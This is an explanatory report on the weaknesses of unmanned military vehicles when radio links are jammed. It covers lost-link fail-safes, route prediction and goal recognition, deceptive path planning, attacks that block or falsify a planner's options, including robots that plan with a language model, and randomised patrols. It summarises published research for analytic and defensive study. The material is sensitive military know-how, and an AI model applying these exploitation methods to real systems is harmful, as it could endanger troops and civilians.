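# Predictable behaviour and exploitable weaknesses of unmanned military systems when communications are denied

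## Unmanned systems, their radio links and two kinds of predictability

An unmanned system consists of an air, land or sea vehicle with no crew aboard, its control station and the links between them. Armed forces use these systems to watch ground and sea for long periods, deal with mines and roadside bombs, carry supplies and strike targets. Because the crew sits elsewhere, software and standing orders determine much of the vehicle's moment-to-moment behaviour. Examples include a route planner, a timetable, a rule for what to do when the radio goes silent and a program that finds trucks in video. These tend to produce the same behaviour in the same circumstances. The vehicle's own side wants this predictability because its troops and aircraft have to work around the machine, but an opponent who watches for long enough can also come to rely on it.

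Relying on a radio link makes the problem worse because an opponent can cut the link. While it works, an operator can notice that something looks wrong and change the plan. Without it, the vehicle can only follow a fixed rule or choose within limits that its designers and commanders set beforehand.

### The parts of an unmanned system

Much of the system behind the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone for reconnaissance and strikes, is outside the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet defines the system as the aircraft with their sensors and weapons, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment, and the crews who operate and maintain them. The unit cost of $56.5 million, in 2011 dollars, covers four aircraft, the station and the link. A pilot and a sensor operator fly each mission. A crew at a station near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct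 radio link, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest by satellite. Each flight therefore depends on two stations and two kinds of radio link. A hobbyist's quadcopter has the same parts on a smaller scale, with a phone or tablet as the control station.

An unmanned system has six parts that matter in this report. The vehicle carries the engine and the flight computer. Its sensors, usually cameras, observe its surroundings. A navigation unit works out the vehicle's position, most often from the signals of satellites such as those of GPS. People monitor the vehicle and give orders from the control station. The command link carries those orders to the vehicle, and the data link brings video and status reports back.

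*The Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aircraft System Components* (2021), published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body of air-power specialists, describes how each component has its own weakness. A camera gives its crew a detailed view of a very small area but shows nothing outside it. Taliban fighters reportedly hid trucks from American drones by parking under trees and laying mattresses over the warm engines. A control station's steady transmissions can reveal its location. An aircraft is especially likely to crash if it loses its radio link while approaching to land.

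Unmanned vehicles differ in the links they rely on. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's *SoK* (2026), a survey of 1,899 studies of security in unmanned vehicles, sorts a working vehicle's links into four groups: to the control station, to other vehicles, to fixed infrastructure such as mobile-phone networks, and to satellites. Underwater vehicles mostly use sound, because radio fades within a short distance in water.

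### Jamming, spoofing and the state of a link

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as genuine. Both act on receivers, so their effect depends on which receiver the opponent reaches.

Noise at the vehicle's command receiver stops new orders from arriving, though the operator may still see good video from the vehicle. Noise at the control station lets orders go out but prevents the operator from seeing their effect. If the noise covers satellite navigation, the operator keeps control of a vehicle that has lost track of its position. Satellite navigation is the easiest of the three to jam. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre compares the strength of its signal at the Earth's surface to a 25-watt light bulb seen from 10,000 miles away, and the usual antenna has to accept signals from almost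 the whole sky, which also lets in interference from many directions.

Spoofing is harder to do than jamming and harder to notice. Jamming usually causes a sudden loss of data, but the first sign of spoofing may be a position report that conflicts with everything else the crew knows. A false navigation signal gives the vehicle a plausible but wrong position, and the autopilot then steers to correct an error that does not exist. False commands can divert the vehicle if the link cannot reliably verify who sent them. False status data misleads the operators about what the vehicle is doing. Cameras and other sensors are also vulnerable to both attacks, since a strong source at the right wavelength can blind a sensor or feed it false information.

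A radio link can be degraded or intermittent without being lost completely, and the two conditions call for different responses. A degraded link still works, but with errors, delay or poor video, so the operator keeps control but reacts late. An intermittent link drops out and comes back, so the operator's control is interrupted. In a communications-denied place or period, the link is unusable because of jamming, terrain or distance. The vehicle cannot always distinguish these conditions, since ten seconds of silence could be a short gap or the start of a long outage. Designers therefore set a waiting time before the vehicle begins any lost-link procedure (the preset behaviour for a silent link).

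Spare links help less than one might expect. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe a paradox of redundancy, in which an opponent who jams the better link can push the vehicle onto a weaker one that is easier to attack. They also warn that links are tied to mission plans and fail-safe modes, so a fault in one can put the whole vehicle into an unexpected state. As well as cutting a vehicle's communications, an opponent can therefore sometimes use a jammer to control it crudely, by triggering whatever its designers arranged to happen next.

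### Autonomy, one function at a time

Autonomy means a machine carries out a given function without operator input at that moment. The term applies to individual functions, so calling a whole vehicle "autonomous" gives little information.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the US Department of Defense to stop ranking vehicles by "levels of autonomy", partly because one vehicle can sit at several levels at once. The report came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, whose task force had read many studies that used such levels. It proposed instead a framework for dividing functions between people and machines. Grabowski and Rajkowski's *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (2013) reviewed more than 100 American planning documents for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and found their definitions somewhat inconsistent.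 Some documents used "autonomous" only for machines that can cope with situations their designers did not foresee, and "automatic" for those that follow a fixed program. The Board used a plainer definition, which counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. That definition is more useful here because an opponent can exploit a one-line rule as readily as sophisticated planning software.

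Take an unarmed reconnaissance drone that searches a road for trucks.

- **Steering.** The flight computer holds height, speed and heading. No person touches the controls.
- **Navigation.** The computer fixes its position by satellite and flies through a list of waypoints. The operator can change the list.
- **Recognition.** Software draws a box around anything that resembles a truck, and an analyst decides which boxes really hold one.
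- **Engagement.** The drone has no weapon. A person passes the truck's position to an artillery unit, whose commander decides whether to fire.

The same aircraft is thus autonomous in steering, mostly autonomous in navigation, half autonomous in recognition and not at all autonomous in engagement. If jamming cuts both links, the drone still steers itself and flies its waypoints, but nobody can amend them. The software keeps drawing boxes with no analyst to check them, and the artillery receives nothing. If the drone carried a warhead, somebody would have to decide before take-off whether a box from the software was reason enough to attack, a question on which the United States has a directive. Jamming removes the person from functions that the person and the machine used to share, without making the machine more capable. Any authority the machine then has is delegated authority, meaning the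 decisions a commander allows it to take without asking, within stated limits.

### Predictable to whom?

"Predictable" has two meanings in this field. A military wants high operator predictability, which is how well its own side can foresee what a vehicle will do, but low adversary predictability, which is how well an opponent who observes the vehicle can foresee the same thing.

Debates about military AI are mostly about whether a system is predictable to its own users. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, says that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. Predictability to the enemy is an unwanted side effect, because both sides can easily learn a fixed rule.

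Operator predictability can be high while adversary predictability is low. A drone might have four possible corridors for its flight home. Before take-off, the crew picks one at random, loads it into the drone and tells its own air-defence gunners. The gunners then know which corridor the drone will use, while an opponent who has studied every previous flight has only a one-in-four chance of guessing it. If the crew used the same corridor every day, both kinds of predictability would be high.

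A drone can also be more predictable to an opponent than to its own operators. Suppose the manufacturer set a default height for the return flight and the operators never read that page of the manual. An opponent who has watched twenty returns may then know better than the operators how high the drone will fly.

Computer scientists who work on automated planning have defined the distinction precisely. *Explicability?* (2018) separates an agent's goal from its plan, the steps it takes to get there, and notes that hiding one does not necessarily hide the other. An opponent may know that a supply vehicle is heading for a certain depot without knowing which road it will take.

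Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, went on to search for plans that a friend can read and an enemy cannot. In their example, factories A and B each start with two packages, and a truck must deliver two of the four, which makes six possible pairs. A friendly observer has a barcode database and can tell which factory each package came from, while a hostile observer sees only identical packages. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can narrow the pair down to four possibilities. If it takes both from A, the friend knows the exact pair, but the enemy still can't rule out any of the six.

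A plan's score is the difference between the number of goals the enemy still thinks possible and the number the friend still thinks possible, divided by one less than the total number of goals. Two packages from A score (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, the best possible result. A mixed load scores (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4.

This example depends on the barcodes. The method requires the planner to know what each observer can sense and already knows, and if both have the same information, the robot cannot inform one without informing the other. A planner can know its own side's sensors but can only estimate the enemy's, and a captured code list would immediately remove the difference in information. Even when that difference exists, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes, a robot may have to make itself less clear to its friends in order to hide more from its adversaries. Losing the link adds a further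 constraint, because the crew can no longer announce a change of the drone's corridor to everyone who needs to know and must rely on whatever was set at both ends of the link before departure.

### When a regularity becomes a vulnerability

A regularity is something the vehicle always does, while a vulnerability also depends on an opponent. US military doctrine on operations security, the practice of keeping an opponent from working out one's plans from visible activity, has a workable test for telling them apart. According to *Operations Security* (2012), a vulnerability exists when the adversary can collect the important information, analyse it correctly and act on it in time, and so gain an advantage. The Department of the Navy's training text *DON OPSEC* (2026) still gives essentially the same test.

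An unmanned supply vehicle that crosses the same ford at six every morning is at risk from its routine only if an opponent can exploit it. The opponent has to see the vehicle there more than once, recognise the timetable, and get an ambush party or a mine to the ford before the unit moves or changes its hours. Destroying the vehicle also has to be worth the trouble. If the opponent needs eight days to spot the pattern and the unit moves every five, the regularity does no harm. It can become harmful without any change in the vehicle, for example if the opponent acquires cheap drones that photograph the ford every hour. *Operations Security* therefore calls for a fresh threat analysis whenever new information arrives about what the adversary can collect.

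An opponent can learn that a drone always turns left after losing its link without knowing why. *OPSEC Indicators*, an older piece of joint doctrine, explains that an adversary adds repeated behaviour to its profile of a force even when the purpose of that behaviour is unclear.

Removing a regularity has drawbacks. Under the doctrine, commanders should leave out a protective measure that would harm the mission more than the adversary could. A measure may also reveal plans to the adversary, as when fresh camouflage on a previously uncamouflaged site suggests that an operation is near.

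Some predictable behaviour cannot be removed. Grabowski and Rajkowski wrote their survey while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing an unmanned ship to trail submarines for months at a time. They asked whether a submarine captain who realised that the ship had no crew could lure it into a crowded shipping lane and cause an incident. This was a thought experiment that had not been tried in practice, but it applies the test to a hard case. The ship's purpose is to follow submarines, so its designers cannot remove that behaviour. They could make it harder for the captain to discover that nobody is aboard, or give the ship rules for busy waters that stop it being lured this way, but a captain could then try to learn those rules.

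### What the Defense Science Board found in 2012

The Defense Science Board reported in July 2012 that the United States had gone from 54 deployed unmanned systems in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had driven most of that growth, and neither opponent could contest the air. The Board wrote in its summary that "most" experience with unmanned systems had come from benign environments with unchallenged air superiority, and in a later chapter that "all" of it had. No American unmanned aircraft carried countermeasures at the time. The Board named physical attack, jamming and cyber-attack as the dangers programme managers should consider, and asked the services to set up red teams, which play the opponent to find a system's weaknesses.

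The Board's main technical worry was delay. When a threat appears near a remotely operated vehicle, information about it must reach the control station, where the crew must work out a new plan with little help from software and send it back. A slow link lengthens every exchange, and if the link breaks, the vehicle continues with the old plan. The Board thought it would help to have onboard mission management software that detects an event, assesses the situation and replans. Such software would also give the vehicle a sensible response when communications failed. Until it was available, the Board judged, the less autonomous aircraft would remain "extremely vulnerable" because they depended on links. Even without a jammer, an enemy might disrupt those links by outbidding the United States for commercial satellite capacity. The Board did not discuss the denial of GPS to ground vehicles and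 low-flying aircraft beyond saying that the threat was well known.

This was expert judgement about a kind of war in which the systems had not yet been used. Its diagnosis that the systems depend on their radio links looks sound. Onboard software is a less complete remedy than it may appear, because it removes the delay but also gives the vehicle a set of responses that an opponent can provoke, watch and learn. The Board wanted the services to make more use of proven functions, including automatic return to base after loss of communications, which is very regular behaviour.

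Designs changed slowly. In 2021 the Joint Air Power Competence Centre still wrote that a decade of relatively benign missions had led developers to improve sensors and neglect self-protection. Later fighting, above all the war in Ukraine from 2022, provided the contested conditions that the Board had lacked. By 2026 official guidance drew on this fighting. The War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook* describes a counter-drone guide that incorporates lessons from operations in the Middle East and battlefields in Europe.

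An opponent can study a vehicle's regularities in stages, starting with its movement. The opponent can guess the destination from a half-completed path and work out a schedule from many paths over many days. Jamming then exposes the vehicle's fallback behaviour when it loses its link or position fix. If the vehicle continues its mission, it depends on onboard recognition, which makes errors that the opponent can look for. The possible consequences of those errors depend on how much the commander authorised the vehicle to do before contact was lost.

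## Predicting a vehicle's route and disguising it

An opponent who can see an unmanned vehicle can usually see part of its route. Most route-planning software searches for the path that minimises distance, time, fuel use, exposure to enemy radar or some combination of these. It normally produces the same path when given the same map, start and destination.

Better planning makes a vehicle's route easier to predict. *Cryptic Information and Behavior Generation for Competitive Environments* (Cox, 2009), an American patent on making autonomous vehicles harder to anticipate, explains that in most cases only one plan is best, and that the map, the vehicle's limits and the criteria for judging plans determine which one. An opponent with a good map and a fair idea of what the vehicle's owners want can therefore find the same route with different planning software. This holds even for routes that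 avoid radar, because an opponent knows where its own radars are. Encrypting the orders doesn't help if the opponent can work out what they must be. When Cox applied for the patent in 2005, the standards that the United States was developing for controlling unmanned vehicles did not address predictability.

Planning software also leaves recognisable patterns in a route. A planner that works on a square grid tends to turn at fixed angles, while one that joins randomly chosen points tends to leave small kinks. Some researchers call these patterns "tells", as in poker. In air-defence research, classifiers have distinguished families of planner with high accuracy from track data alone. The defender can then use a planner from the same family to generate a route to each possible target and see which best matches the track. A network can instead be trained to predict targets directly from tracks,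 but this takes a great deal of data, and the network needs retraining whenever the layout of targets changes.

### Inferring the destination from part of a path

Goal recognition means inferring where an agent is heading from the part of its path already seen. The observer starts with a map and a list of possible goals, and works out for each goal how much of a detour the path so far would be. The longer the detour, the less likely the goal:

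P(goal | path seen) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × excess)

Here P(goal) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the vehicle moved. The excess is the length of the best route to that goal that includes the path seen so far, minus the length of the best route to it overall. β sets how efficient the observer expects the vehicle to be. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, use this form with β set to 1 and credit it to earlier work on robot motion by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa.

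Suppose a supply vehicle is heading for one of two depots, which the observer considers equally likely. Its path so far lies on the shortest route to depot A, so the excess for A is zero. If the vehicle were going to depot B, it would drive 2 km further than necessary. With β at 1 per km, A has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and B has a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14. The probability of A is then 1/1.14, or 88%.

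The vehicle's past trips enter the calculation through P(goal). If they had led the observer to think B three times as likely as A, the same stretch of path would make A only 71% likely. The result also depends on β. If A and B start out equally likely, an observer who expects a sloppy driver and sets β at 0.5 would give A a 73% probability, while one who expects near-perfect efficiency and sets it at 3 would give A more than 99%.

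The driver could instead choose a route on which the excess is 1 km for both depots. The two weights would then be equal, so the observer would stay at 50%, and the disguise would add 1 km to the journey. Driving an extra kilometre in a circle near the start would not help, because the excesses would rise from 0 and 2 km to 1 and 3 km and the observer would still put A at 88%. The distance already driven counts equally against every goal, so it cancels out, and only the start and the present position affect the result. A good disguise therefore depends on being in places that suit several goals about equally well.

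*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) derives a similar model by assuming that the observer expects the vehicle to keep its costs down, but with some randomness. The probability of a path then falls exponentially as its cost rises. In the limiting case that corresponds to β = 0, the observer expects aimless movement and learns nothing from the path. The vehicle cannot mislead such an observer, so its best plan is to take the shortest route.

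All of this requires a complete list of the vehicle's possible goals. If the vehicle is going to a third depot the observer doesn't know about, the formula still divides all the probability between A and B.

### What supporting vehicles reveal about troops

A vehicle's path can also reveal people who are out of sight. In November 2017 the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, ran an experiment in which a naval special warfare team had to land on San Clemente Island and cross it to a known target. Unmanned vehicles provided reconnaissance and transport. Researchers at the school had been developing software that continually recommends near-optimal positions for such vehicles, so that they can sense what the team needs to know and stay in radio contact. The best positions depend on where the team is, so an opponent could use the vehicles' positions to work out the team's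 location.

In *Red Cell Analysis of a Mobile Networked Control System*, Wigington, Yoshida and Horner took the opponent's part and tried to predict the team's path without seeing the team. They used twelve models to forecast the vehicles' movements, one for each coordinate of each vehicle. They then fed these forecasts into another model, trained on the 2017 data to relate the team's position to the vehicles' positions, which produced a predicted path for the team.

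For the main test, their colleague Bryan Lowry altered the 2017 data to give the team a new path and objective, and simulated the vehicles' positions to match. Over a 24-minute prediction, the team's predicted path differed from its simulated path by 39 metres on average. The largest error, 75 metres, came about halfway through, and the two paths then moved closer together again.

Those errors are small enough to be useful to an ambush party or an artillery battery, but the test gave the opponent nearly every advantage. Wigington (2021), in *Red Cell Analysis for Mobile Networked Control Systems*, the master's thesis behind the article, calls it a worst case. The opponent could observe the vehicles perfectly, knew how the force had deployed before and how its systems were set up, and had training data with time-stamped positions that linked the team to its vehicles. In a war, an opponent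 would have to steal such data or collect it by watching many exercises. Wigington also describes a "more likely" case in which the opponent can't see the team during the mission but still has similar training data. The terrain helped too, since a small island limits the routes a team can take. The test path was a modified version of the training data, so the 39-metre result is weak evidence of how the models would do in another place or against different positioning software.

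The other test used the 2017 experiment itself, and the model predicted the path that the team had planned but did not take. The three researchers count this as a success because it identified the team's intentions. An opponent who wanted to know the objective would probably agree, but an ambush along the predicted path would have missed the team.

The result is more convincing as a warning that any software that positions vehicles to suit a hidden team makes their movements depend on the team's. An observer can try to learn that dependence. Jamming would probably strengthen it, because vehicles that relay radio signals have to stay closer to the people they serve when those signals don't carry far. Wigington proposes running the same analysis on one's own vehicles in near real time and changing their courses when they reveal too much about the team. This would reduce sensing or radio coverage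 somewhat, since the software had already chosen positions close to the best available.

### Altering what the planner has to work with

An opponent who understands a vehicle's route planner may be able to change the route as well as predict it. In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) studied opponents who remove some of the actions available to a planner. For a ground vehicle, this might mean blocking a road or a bridge. The planner, working as designed, then finds the best remaining route, which may be far longer, or finds that no route exists.

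One of the two planners attacked was D* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that revises its route as it discovers obstacles. An earlier version guided unmanned ground vehicles in a DARPA programme. In random problems in a 15-by-15 maze, removing one move made the route less efficient or impossible in 66.9% of cases, and removing two did so in 82.7%. The other planner, Fast Downward, handles general problems such as deciding which aircraft should carry which cargo. In some sets of problems from an international planning competition, removing three of more than 500 actions made 70% of the problems unsolvable.

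An opponent can look for the most damaging action to remove by deleting each step of the plan in turn and planning again, which takes one run of the planner per step. For several removals at once, the number of runs grows too fast for this to be practical, and Vie and colleagues proved that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They instead collected the removals that did the most damage in small problems and looked for similar places in large ones. An opponent can therefore do a lot of harm without the best planner or the best attack.

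A maze has few alternative routes, so these figures probably overstate what an opponent could do to an aircraft or to a vehicle in open country. Mountain roads and river crossings are more like the maze. Supplying false data may be easier than physically blocking a route. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) considers robots that plan with a language model and an opponent who changes an object's recorded location without moving the object. Jamming makes both blocked roads and false data harder to detect, because no operator can question a strange detour.

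### Routes that mislead an observer

The simplest way for a vehicle to be less predictable is to move at random. Some route planners already use some randomness. A rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, picks random points and connects those it can reach until a branch gets to the goal. An improved version, RRT*, keeps reconnecting the branches to shorten the route, which also makes it easier for an observer to predict.

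*Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) presents Adversarial RRT*, a planner that balances keeping a path short against misleading an observer about the vehicle's goal. It multiplies the length of each stretch of path by (1 − αD), where D scores how misleading the stretch is and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much that matters. If α is 0.6 and D is 0.5, 100 metres of path count as only 70. The planner estimates D with a neural network trained to predict a vehicle's goal from its track. One version of the score is high when the network rates all the goals about equally likely, and the other is high when it rates a wrong goal as very likely.

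A simulation tested the planner against a separate observer network trained on 40,000 near-optimal paths to five goals. On ordinary RRT* paths, the observer named the right goal 46% of the time, averaged over the whole journey, including the early part, when the path gives little evidence of the goal. When the planner chose paths to make the observer confident in a wrong goal, accuracy fell to 10%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the disguised paths were leading the observer to wrong goals. These paths were at most 16% longer than optimal. Plain RRT also confused the observer, but its paths were 40% longer than optimal.

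Disguising the route added more distance on a map meant to resemble drone delivery, which measured 10 km on each side and had an aircraft flying at 90 metres per second. The disguised paths there were 29% longer than optimal, and the observer's accuracy fell from 47% to 19%. Nichols and colleagues also simulated a pirate that keeps heading for whichever goal the observer currently thinks most likely. A vehicle with valuable cargo reached its goal before the pirate on 52.8% of ordinary paths and 75.4% of disguised ones. This measure is more useful than accuracy because it includes what happens when an opponent acts on a wrong guess.

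Savas and colleagues tested their own planner on people. It handles uncertain conditions, such as variable traffic, and can mislead by exaggeration, moving as if towards a decoy goal, or by ambiguity, keeping all the goals about equally likely for as long as possible. In one study, 320 people recruited online looked at part of a route through a small grid and guessed which of two goals it led to. The planner's exaggerated routes produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route did, and twice as often as routes from an earlier method that makes small local changes to a path. In a second study with four goals and 240 people, the planner did better than a simple rule of visiting a decoy first.

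The same researchers planned journeys through Manhattan using real data on travel speeds and required an 80% chance of arriving on time. With 40 minutes, the vehicle could head towards the decoy before turning to its real goal, but with 30 it had to take the shortest route. A drone low on battery would also have less scope for detours, and an opponent who can estimate its remaining range can also estimate how far it can detour to mislead them.

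### An observer who can act on a guess

The tests on networks and people measured how well a route changes an observer's beliefs. A military opponent will also act on its beliefs, for example by blocking a road, and the vehicle needs to influence that decision.

Suppose a vehicle is going to depot A, and an observer who thinks it may be going to A or B can block one of two bridges. Blocking the east bridge adds 6 km to a journey to A and nothing to a journey to B. Blocking the west bridge adds 4 km to a journey to B and nothing to a journey to A. If the observer thinks the depots are equally likely, blocking the east bridge adds 3 km on average and blocking the west adds 2 km, so the observer blocks the east bridge. Keeping the observer undecided therefore fails, and the vehicle needs to push the probability of A below 40% to make the west bridge the better one to block. Under the cost-difference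 formula with β at 1 per km, this takes a route whose excess for A is about 0.4 km greater than its excess for B, so a feint that adds as little as 0.4 km could save the vehicle 6 km.

In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) built a planner that chooses paths with little value of information to the observer, meaning that seeing the path does little to improve the observer's decisions. They tested it on two simulated grids, where the observer could place one obstacle, against older deceptive planners and a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible intervention. The older planners sometimes wasted distance on feints towards goals where the observer could not interfere.

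The new planner's advantage was mostly confined to a period that Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when small movements change the observer's belief a lot and the observer's choice greatly affects the journey. The window ran from the first step to the fifth on one grid and from the 19th to the 30th on the other. When the observer intervened outside it, the results were mixed, and on one grid the older methods did better. The vehicle's owners would therefore want to know roughly when an opponent is likely to act, which may be harder to learn than the terrain. The grids were also small illustrations that ignored most of what makes real terrain difficult.

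### Variation that friendly units can predict

When communications are down, the crew cannot announce changes of route, so these would confuse friendly units as well as the enemy. Cox's patent deals with this by giving friendly units a shared secret in advance.

Every friendly unit carries the same key, a synchronised clock and the same pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but are identical for anyone who starts it with the same key and time. The units also share a rule for turning the numbers into behaviour. For example, an even number at two o'clock might mean passing to the left of a hill, and an odd number passing to the right. A friendly unit can calculate which side the vehicle will take without any message, while an opponent without the key has only an even chance of guessing correctly. Random patrol schedules rely on the same kind of uncertainty.

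Units have to agree about their surroundings as well as their numbers. Suppose the rule is to turn if an obstacle is less than 500 metres away. A vehicle that measures 495 metres will turn, but a partner that measures 505 metres will expect it to go straight on. Cox proposes rounding the measurements and adding safety margins, so that small disagreements rarely change the outcome. The patent also suggests a secret point, likewise derived from the key, which the vehicle approaches as closely as the threats around it allow. A partner that has missed some of those threats can still make a fair guess about where the vehicle will be. Larger surprises require a short radio message describing the change, after which each unit works out the same new plan for itself.

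An opponent that captures the key, knows the generator and has approximate knowledge of the remaining parts can predict the vehicle nearly as well as its own side can. This may be worse than having no secret, because commanders may take risks in the belief that the vehicle is still unpredictable. A new key restores the protection even if the opponent knows everything else about the system. Cox also suggests giving different groups of units separate keys, so that the loss of one key exposes only one group's arrangements. The other units can then change their behaviour so that the captured key stops working.

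Replacing a key is harder under jamming because the order to change may not get through. The patent proposes loading several keys beforehand. A unit that detects unexpected behaviour in its partner can then try its spare keys until one matches that behaviour. But an opponent who recovers a wreck may get all the keys aboard unless tamper protection destroys them first. Commanders therefore have to weigh the ability to change keys during a long loss of contact against how much a lost vehicle could reveal.

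The patent's only evidence for Cox's scheme is one computer simulation, in which a pursuer fails to catch an evading system while a friendly one keeps pace with it. The simulated systems do not correspond to any real vehicle. The scheme also hides a choice only until the vehicle starts to carry it out. Once the vehicle has gone left of the hill, an observer can see that it has and apply goal recognition to the rest of its path.

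### When the observer knows the method

The network that Nichols and colleagues fooled was trained only on undisguised paths and made no allowance for deception. If there were only two possible goals, an observer who was wrong 90% of the time and knew about the deception could reverse every guess and be right 90% of the time. With five goals and the same error rate, an observer who discarded the first guess and picked at random from the other four would be right 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. A more careful observer would learn from examples of disguised paths.

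Rostobaya and colleagues worked out what happens when the observer expects deception from the start. In their game, a vehicle approaches one of two goals while a defender gradually assigns resources to them and cannot move those resources later. The vehicle's owners want as few resources as possible at the real goal. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The defender knows the vehicle's whole strategy, including the probability of its choosing each path.

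Suppose the defender thinks the vehicle has a 60% chance of heading for one goal and a 40% chance of heading for the other. In the equilibrium, a vehicle bound for the less likely goal always takes a particular route. A vehicle bound for the likelier goal starts on the same route, but turns off at the first turning a third of the time and continues past it two thirds of the time. If the defender sees the vehicle pass the first turning, the likelier goal has a weight of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and the other has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so each goal is now 50% likely. The defender can't do better even though it knows exactly how the vehicle chooses its route, because it doesn't know the outcome of the random choice. That outcome has to stay secret, like the key to a cipher whose method is public.

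Only the vehicle bound for the less likely goal benefited from disguise. On a 10 by 10 grid, it met 6 units of resources on average, because the other kind of vehicle sometimes helped disguise it. A vehicle bound for the likelier goal met 15, the same as if it had announced its destination. The overall average was 11.4 units. A defender who used the simple cost-difference formula and always backed the likelier goal would have got 11 units in place, so the more careful reasoning helped the defender slightly.

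Geography also limits deception. From some starting points, the best strategy was to go straight to the goal, because the two routes separated too soon for either to hide the destination. Adding obstacles reduced the average advantage of deception, although particular layouts could increase it. Ambiguous routes also did better than exaggerated ones in this game. Savas and colleagues had tested only exaggerated routes on people, because earlier research had found them more deceptive. A plausible explanation for the difference is that exaggerated routes lose much of their effect on somebody who expects deception.

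Most supply runs and reconnaissance flights happen more than once, so the observer can learn from earlier trips. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 journeys in a row. On each journey, the observer saw roughly the first half of the path and guessed which of five candidates was the goal. It then saw the whole path and the true goal, and retrained its network on them.

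A fixed method of disguise worked well at first but steadily lost its effect as the observer learned to associate the disguised paths with the real goal. A planner that adjusted its routes after every journey also fell behind, because it was responding to what the observer had known the time before. Cao and colleagues' own planner is designed to anticipate how the observer will learn. It kept the probability of the true goal lower than any other method did throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. In a version of the pirate test, captures rose with every method as the journeys went on, but more slowly with the new planner.

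After each journey, the planner also received the probabilities that the observer had assigned to the five goals, information an army would rarely have. A real force could see where an ambush party had waited, or notice that nobody had come, but it would have to infer the probabilities from its own model of the opponent. If that model were wrong, the planner would adapt to an observer unlike the real one.

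## Patrols that an intruder can time

An observer of a supply run wants to know where the vehicle is going. A patrolling vehicle keeps returning to the same places, which an intruder can easily identify, so the useful thing to hide is when it will next be at each one.

Researchers call the design of patrols against such an intruder adversarial patrolling. The main parts of their models are the sites to protect, the travel times between them, how long an attack takes, and what the intruder knows. An attack might mean cutting through a fence or planting a mine, and the patrol succeeds if a vehicle reaches the site before the intruder finishes. Some models assume that the intruder knows nothing about the patrol, and others that the intruder can see only the target site. The most cautious models assume that the intruder knows where every vehicle is and how it chooses its next move.

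### Ten sites and one vehicle

Suppose one unmanned vehicle guards ten sites and can inspect any one of them in each period. An intruder needs four periods at a site. If the vehicle follows a fixed rotation, it inspects each site every ten periods and catches 40% of intruders who arrive at random times. But an intruder who watches the vehicle leave and starts at once has nine periods before the next inspection, so the vehicle never catches them.

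Now suppose the vehicle picks a site at random in each period, with equal chances and regardless of where it has just been. It has a 90% chance of missing a given site in one period, and a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of missing it four times in a row. It therefore catches about 34% of intruders. Watching it leave doesn't help them, because the odds are the same whenever the attack begins.

Randomising raises the catch rate against a watchful intruder from zero to 34%, but lowers it against a careless one from 40% to 34%, because the vehicle sometimes inspects the same site twice in four periods when once would have been enough. The loss is greater against slow intruders. The rotation catches everyone who needs ten periods or more, while the random patrol misses 35% of those who need ten. The random patrol also leaves long gaps, with a 12% chance after any visit that the vehicle will stay away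 from that site for more than twenty periods. Randomising is therefore worthwhile only against intruders who can time their attack and finish within one round.

No patrol could guarantee more than a 40% chance of catching the intruder here, because the vehicle makes only four visits in four periods and has to share them among ten sites. Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo proved in *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games* (2020) that this limit, the attack time divided by the number of sites, holds on any map. Where the vehicle can go directly from any site to any other, independent random visits achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. In this example they achieve 86% of the limit.

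A partly random patrol can sometimes reach the ceiling. If the intruder needs five periods, the vehicle's owners can divide the ten sites into five pairs, visit the pairs in a fixed order and toss a coin each time to choose which of the two sites to inspect. Every pair then comes up once in any five consecutive periods, so each site has a 50% chance of a visit, compared with 41% for independent random visits. The method needs groups of equal size. If the intruder needs four periods, the owners would have to make two groups of three sites and two of two, and each site in the larger groups would have only a 33% chance of a visit, slightly worse than with independent visits.

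### What an intruder gains by watching

Spacing matters in the same way when several vehicles circle a perimeter. Suppose they pass a given point every ten minutes on average and an intruder needs four minutes to get through. If the intervals are exactly ten minutes, an intruder who starts just after one vehicle passes will be through before the next arrives. If the gaps are completely random, the chance of a vehicle passing during the attack is 33%, because some attacks coincide with two or three vehicles and many with none. Lin (2019), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, found a better plan, in which the base sends out a vehicle with a probability of 40% every four minutes. Any four-minute attack then includes exactly one of these possible passes, so the chance of a vehicle passing is 40% whether or not the intruder has been watching. The defender could do no better even if the vehicles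 were invisible.

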